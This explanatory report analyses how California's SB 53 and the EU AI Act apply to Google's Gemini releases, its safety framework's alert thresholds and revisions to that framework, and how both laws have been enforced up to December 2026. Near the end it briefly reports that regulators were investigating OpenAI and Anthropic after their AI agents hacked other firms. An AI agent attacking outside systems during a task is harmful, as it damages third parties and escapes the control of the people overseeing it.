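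Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the code. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to carrying out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. If they find the risks unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess the model again.

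According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must also send a detailed Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, before the model goes on the market. The Commission says the submission platform keeps the information confidential. The Code calls for public summaries only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office may know a good deal about a model that the model's users don't.

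Signatories also promise to implement their own frameworks. At least once a year, they must review how well they have followed them and record any departures and the reasons. But the Code is not law, so if a company ignored its framework, the AI Office would still have to show that the company had broken the Act, for example by failing to assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Google's parent, Alphabet, has annual revenue of roughly $400 billion, so a 3% fine would be about $12 billion.

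| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a release | Making the model available to a third party for use | First making the model available on the EU market, paid or free |
| Exemption for testing | Access mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Testing before the model is on the market, but not in real-world conditions |
| Safety report | Public, by the time of release | To the AI Office before release; public summaries only where needed |
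| Duty to follow its own framework | Yes, by law | Yes, under the Code, for signatories |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

### If Google repeated the March 2025 release today

Suppose Google released a new model above both computing thresholds in the same way as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would open the model to the public as "experimental" and publish the first model card 22 days later, without results from dangerous-capability tests.

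If Google repeated its 2025 release sequence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would break SB 53 on the first day because it would not have published a transparency report. The model card on day 22 would not fully cure the breach because it would lack the summary of catastrophic-risk results. Google would remain in breach until at least day 34, when it almost certainly published its first such results in 2025.

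The "experimental" label would help Google only if it could show that the main purpose of the release was to develop or evaluate the model. Google could cite Doshi's explanation that such releases serve to collect feedback, but a court would probably reject that argument. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the general public, and most people presumably used it for their own purposes. Companies also learn from their users after any launch, so if collecting feedback were enough, nearly every release would be exempt.

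Google would comply with the EU rules if it finished its risk assessment and sent the AI Office its Model Report before a release, even if it published no model card or test results until three weeks later. If it ran the dangerous-capability tests only after the release, it would break the Code and probably the Act. The published evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro does not rule out that Google ran them that late. Labelling the model "experimental" would make no difference, because it would still be available to the public.

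Gemini 4 Argon is a harder case under SB 53. Google published the model card 13 days after giving selected cybersecurity defenders access. If they received the model mainly to find and repair software flaws, Google had already deployed it, and the transparency report was due on the first day of their access. Google published a post about the model's safety within hours, which would meet the requirement if it contained the necessary summaries. Google could also argue that it was still developing Argon's safeguards and that early access was mainly a trial.

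### If Google answered a cyber alert only with a plan

Suppose a model reaches the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, and Google writes a response plan without adding any safeguards. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to show that Google had failed to comply with its own framework. If Google relies on the Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, the case would depend on that document's wording.

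The Attorney General would have had a strong case under version 1.0, in which Google promised safeguards after an alert, but would have a much weaker one under version 3.1. That version still refers to the "application" of a response plan, so Google would be in breach if it wrote a plan and then ignored it. But if the plan called only for faster work on safeguards for the next model, and Google did that work, the Attorney General would probably lose.

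SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is a further obstacle. It requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model conducts it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Google's cyber threshold, however, concerns the help a model gives to human attackers. Google could argue that this part of its framework deals with a different risk and is not binding under the law.

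The Attorney General could reply that a model able to help skilled attackers may also be able to attack on its own, and that Google published one framework and must follow all of it. The issue would not arise for CBRN weapons, because the definition expressly covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing them.

Proving a breach would also be difficult, because response plans are internal documents. The transparency report would offer some evidence, since Google has to summarise the steps it took under its framework. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks can report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation.

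The AI Office can do more. The Code requires a signatory's framework to be "state-of-the-art" and to describe the safeguards needed at each tier of risk. Google's critical and tracked levels are closer to risk tiers than its alert thresholds are, so the safeguards requirement may not apply to an alert. But whatever the framework required after an alert, the AI Office can ask whether the released model's risks were acceptable and whether Google had done enough to reduce them.

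A response that was lawful in California could therefore fail in the EU. But the AI Office would need evidence that the model was too dangerous without further safeguards, and it would struggle to find that evidence for a model that had passed the alert threshold but was well below the critical level.

### What the law requires when a company revises its framework

SB 53 allows a company to reduce its future duties by rewriting its framework. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". The law also sets no standard for the justification, so the Attorney General could sue if it is missing but would have little basis for challenging a weak one.

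Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, was Google's first revision since SB 53 took effect. If either the option to move the threshold after an alert or the new description of response plans was a material change, Google had to publish a justification by 17 May. Version 3.1 does not contain one.

Google could say that these changes only clarified rules that already left it a lot of discretion. That is plausible for the description of response plans, which appears in a glossary, but less convincing for the option to move the threshold, which was new. If the change was material and Google published no justification elsewhere, it broke SB 53's procedure, even if every model it released was well protected.

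The Code goes further than SB 53 by requiring signatories to explain "how and why" the framework changed in a change log for every update, material or not. They must also give the AI Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. Google's public change log for version 3.1 leaves out the option to move the threshold, though Google may have given the AI Office a fuller account.

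California may eventually take some of these decisions away from companies. In November 2026, the state released recommendations that it set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's life and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A company could then not lower its minimum duties by editing its own framework. These are still proposals, and they would settle the dispute over alerts only if the new standards specified what must happen after an alert.

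### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a regulator acting against Google over either dispute, or of a formal complaint against it under the new laws. Neither authority has published guidance on what Google must do when a model reaches an alert threshold.

Google may, however, have received questions from the AI Office, which sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

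Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests but did not name them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Google did not immediately reply when asked whether it was one of them. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how much access companies give to outside evaluators, which was also one of the UK parliamentarians' main concerns. Hassabis could leave their letter unanswered, but a company that ignores the Commission risks a second request and then a fine.

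The AI Office's publicly reported inquiries concern companies other than Google DeepMind. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, though lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered those incidents. The Commission's questions to the same two companies were also the main enforcement news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) on 24 November.

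The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so campaigners with evidence of a new breach could now take it to a regulator. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on critical safety incidents, but it must anonymise them, so they will not show whether Google was involved.
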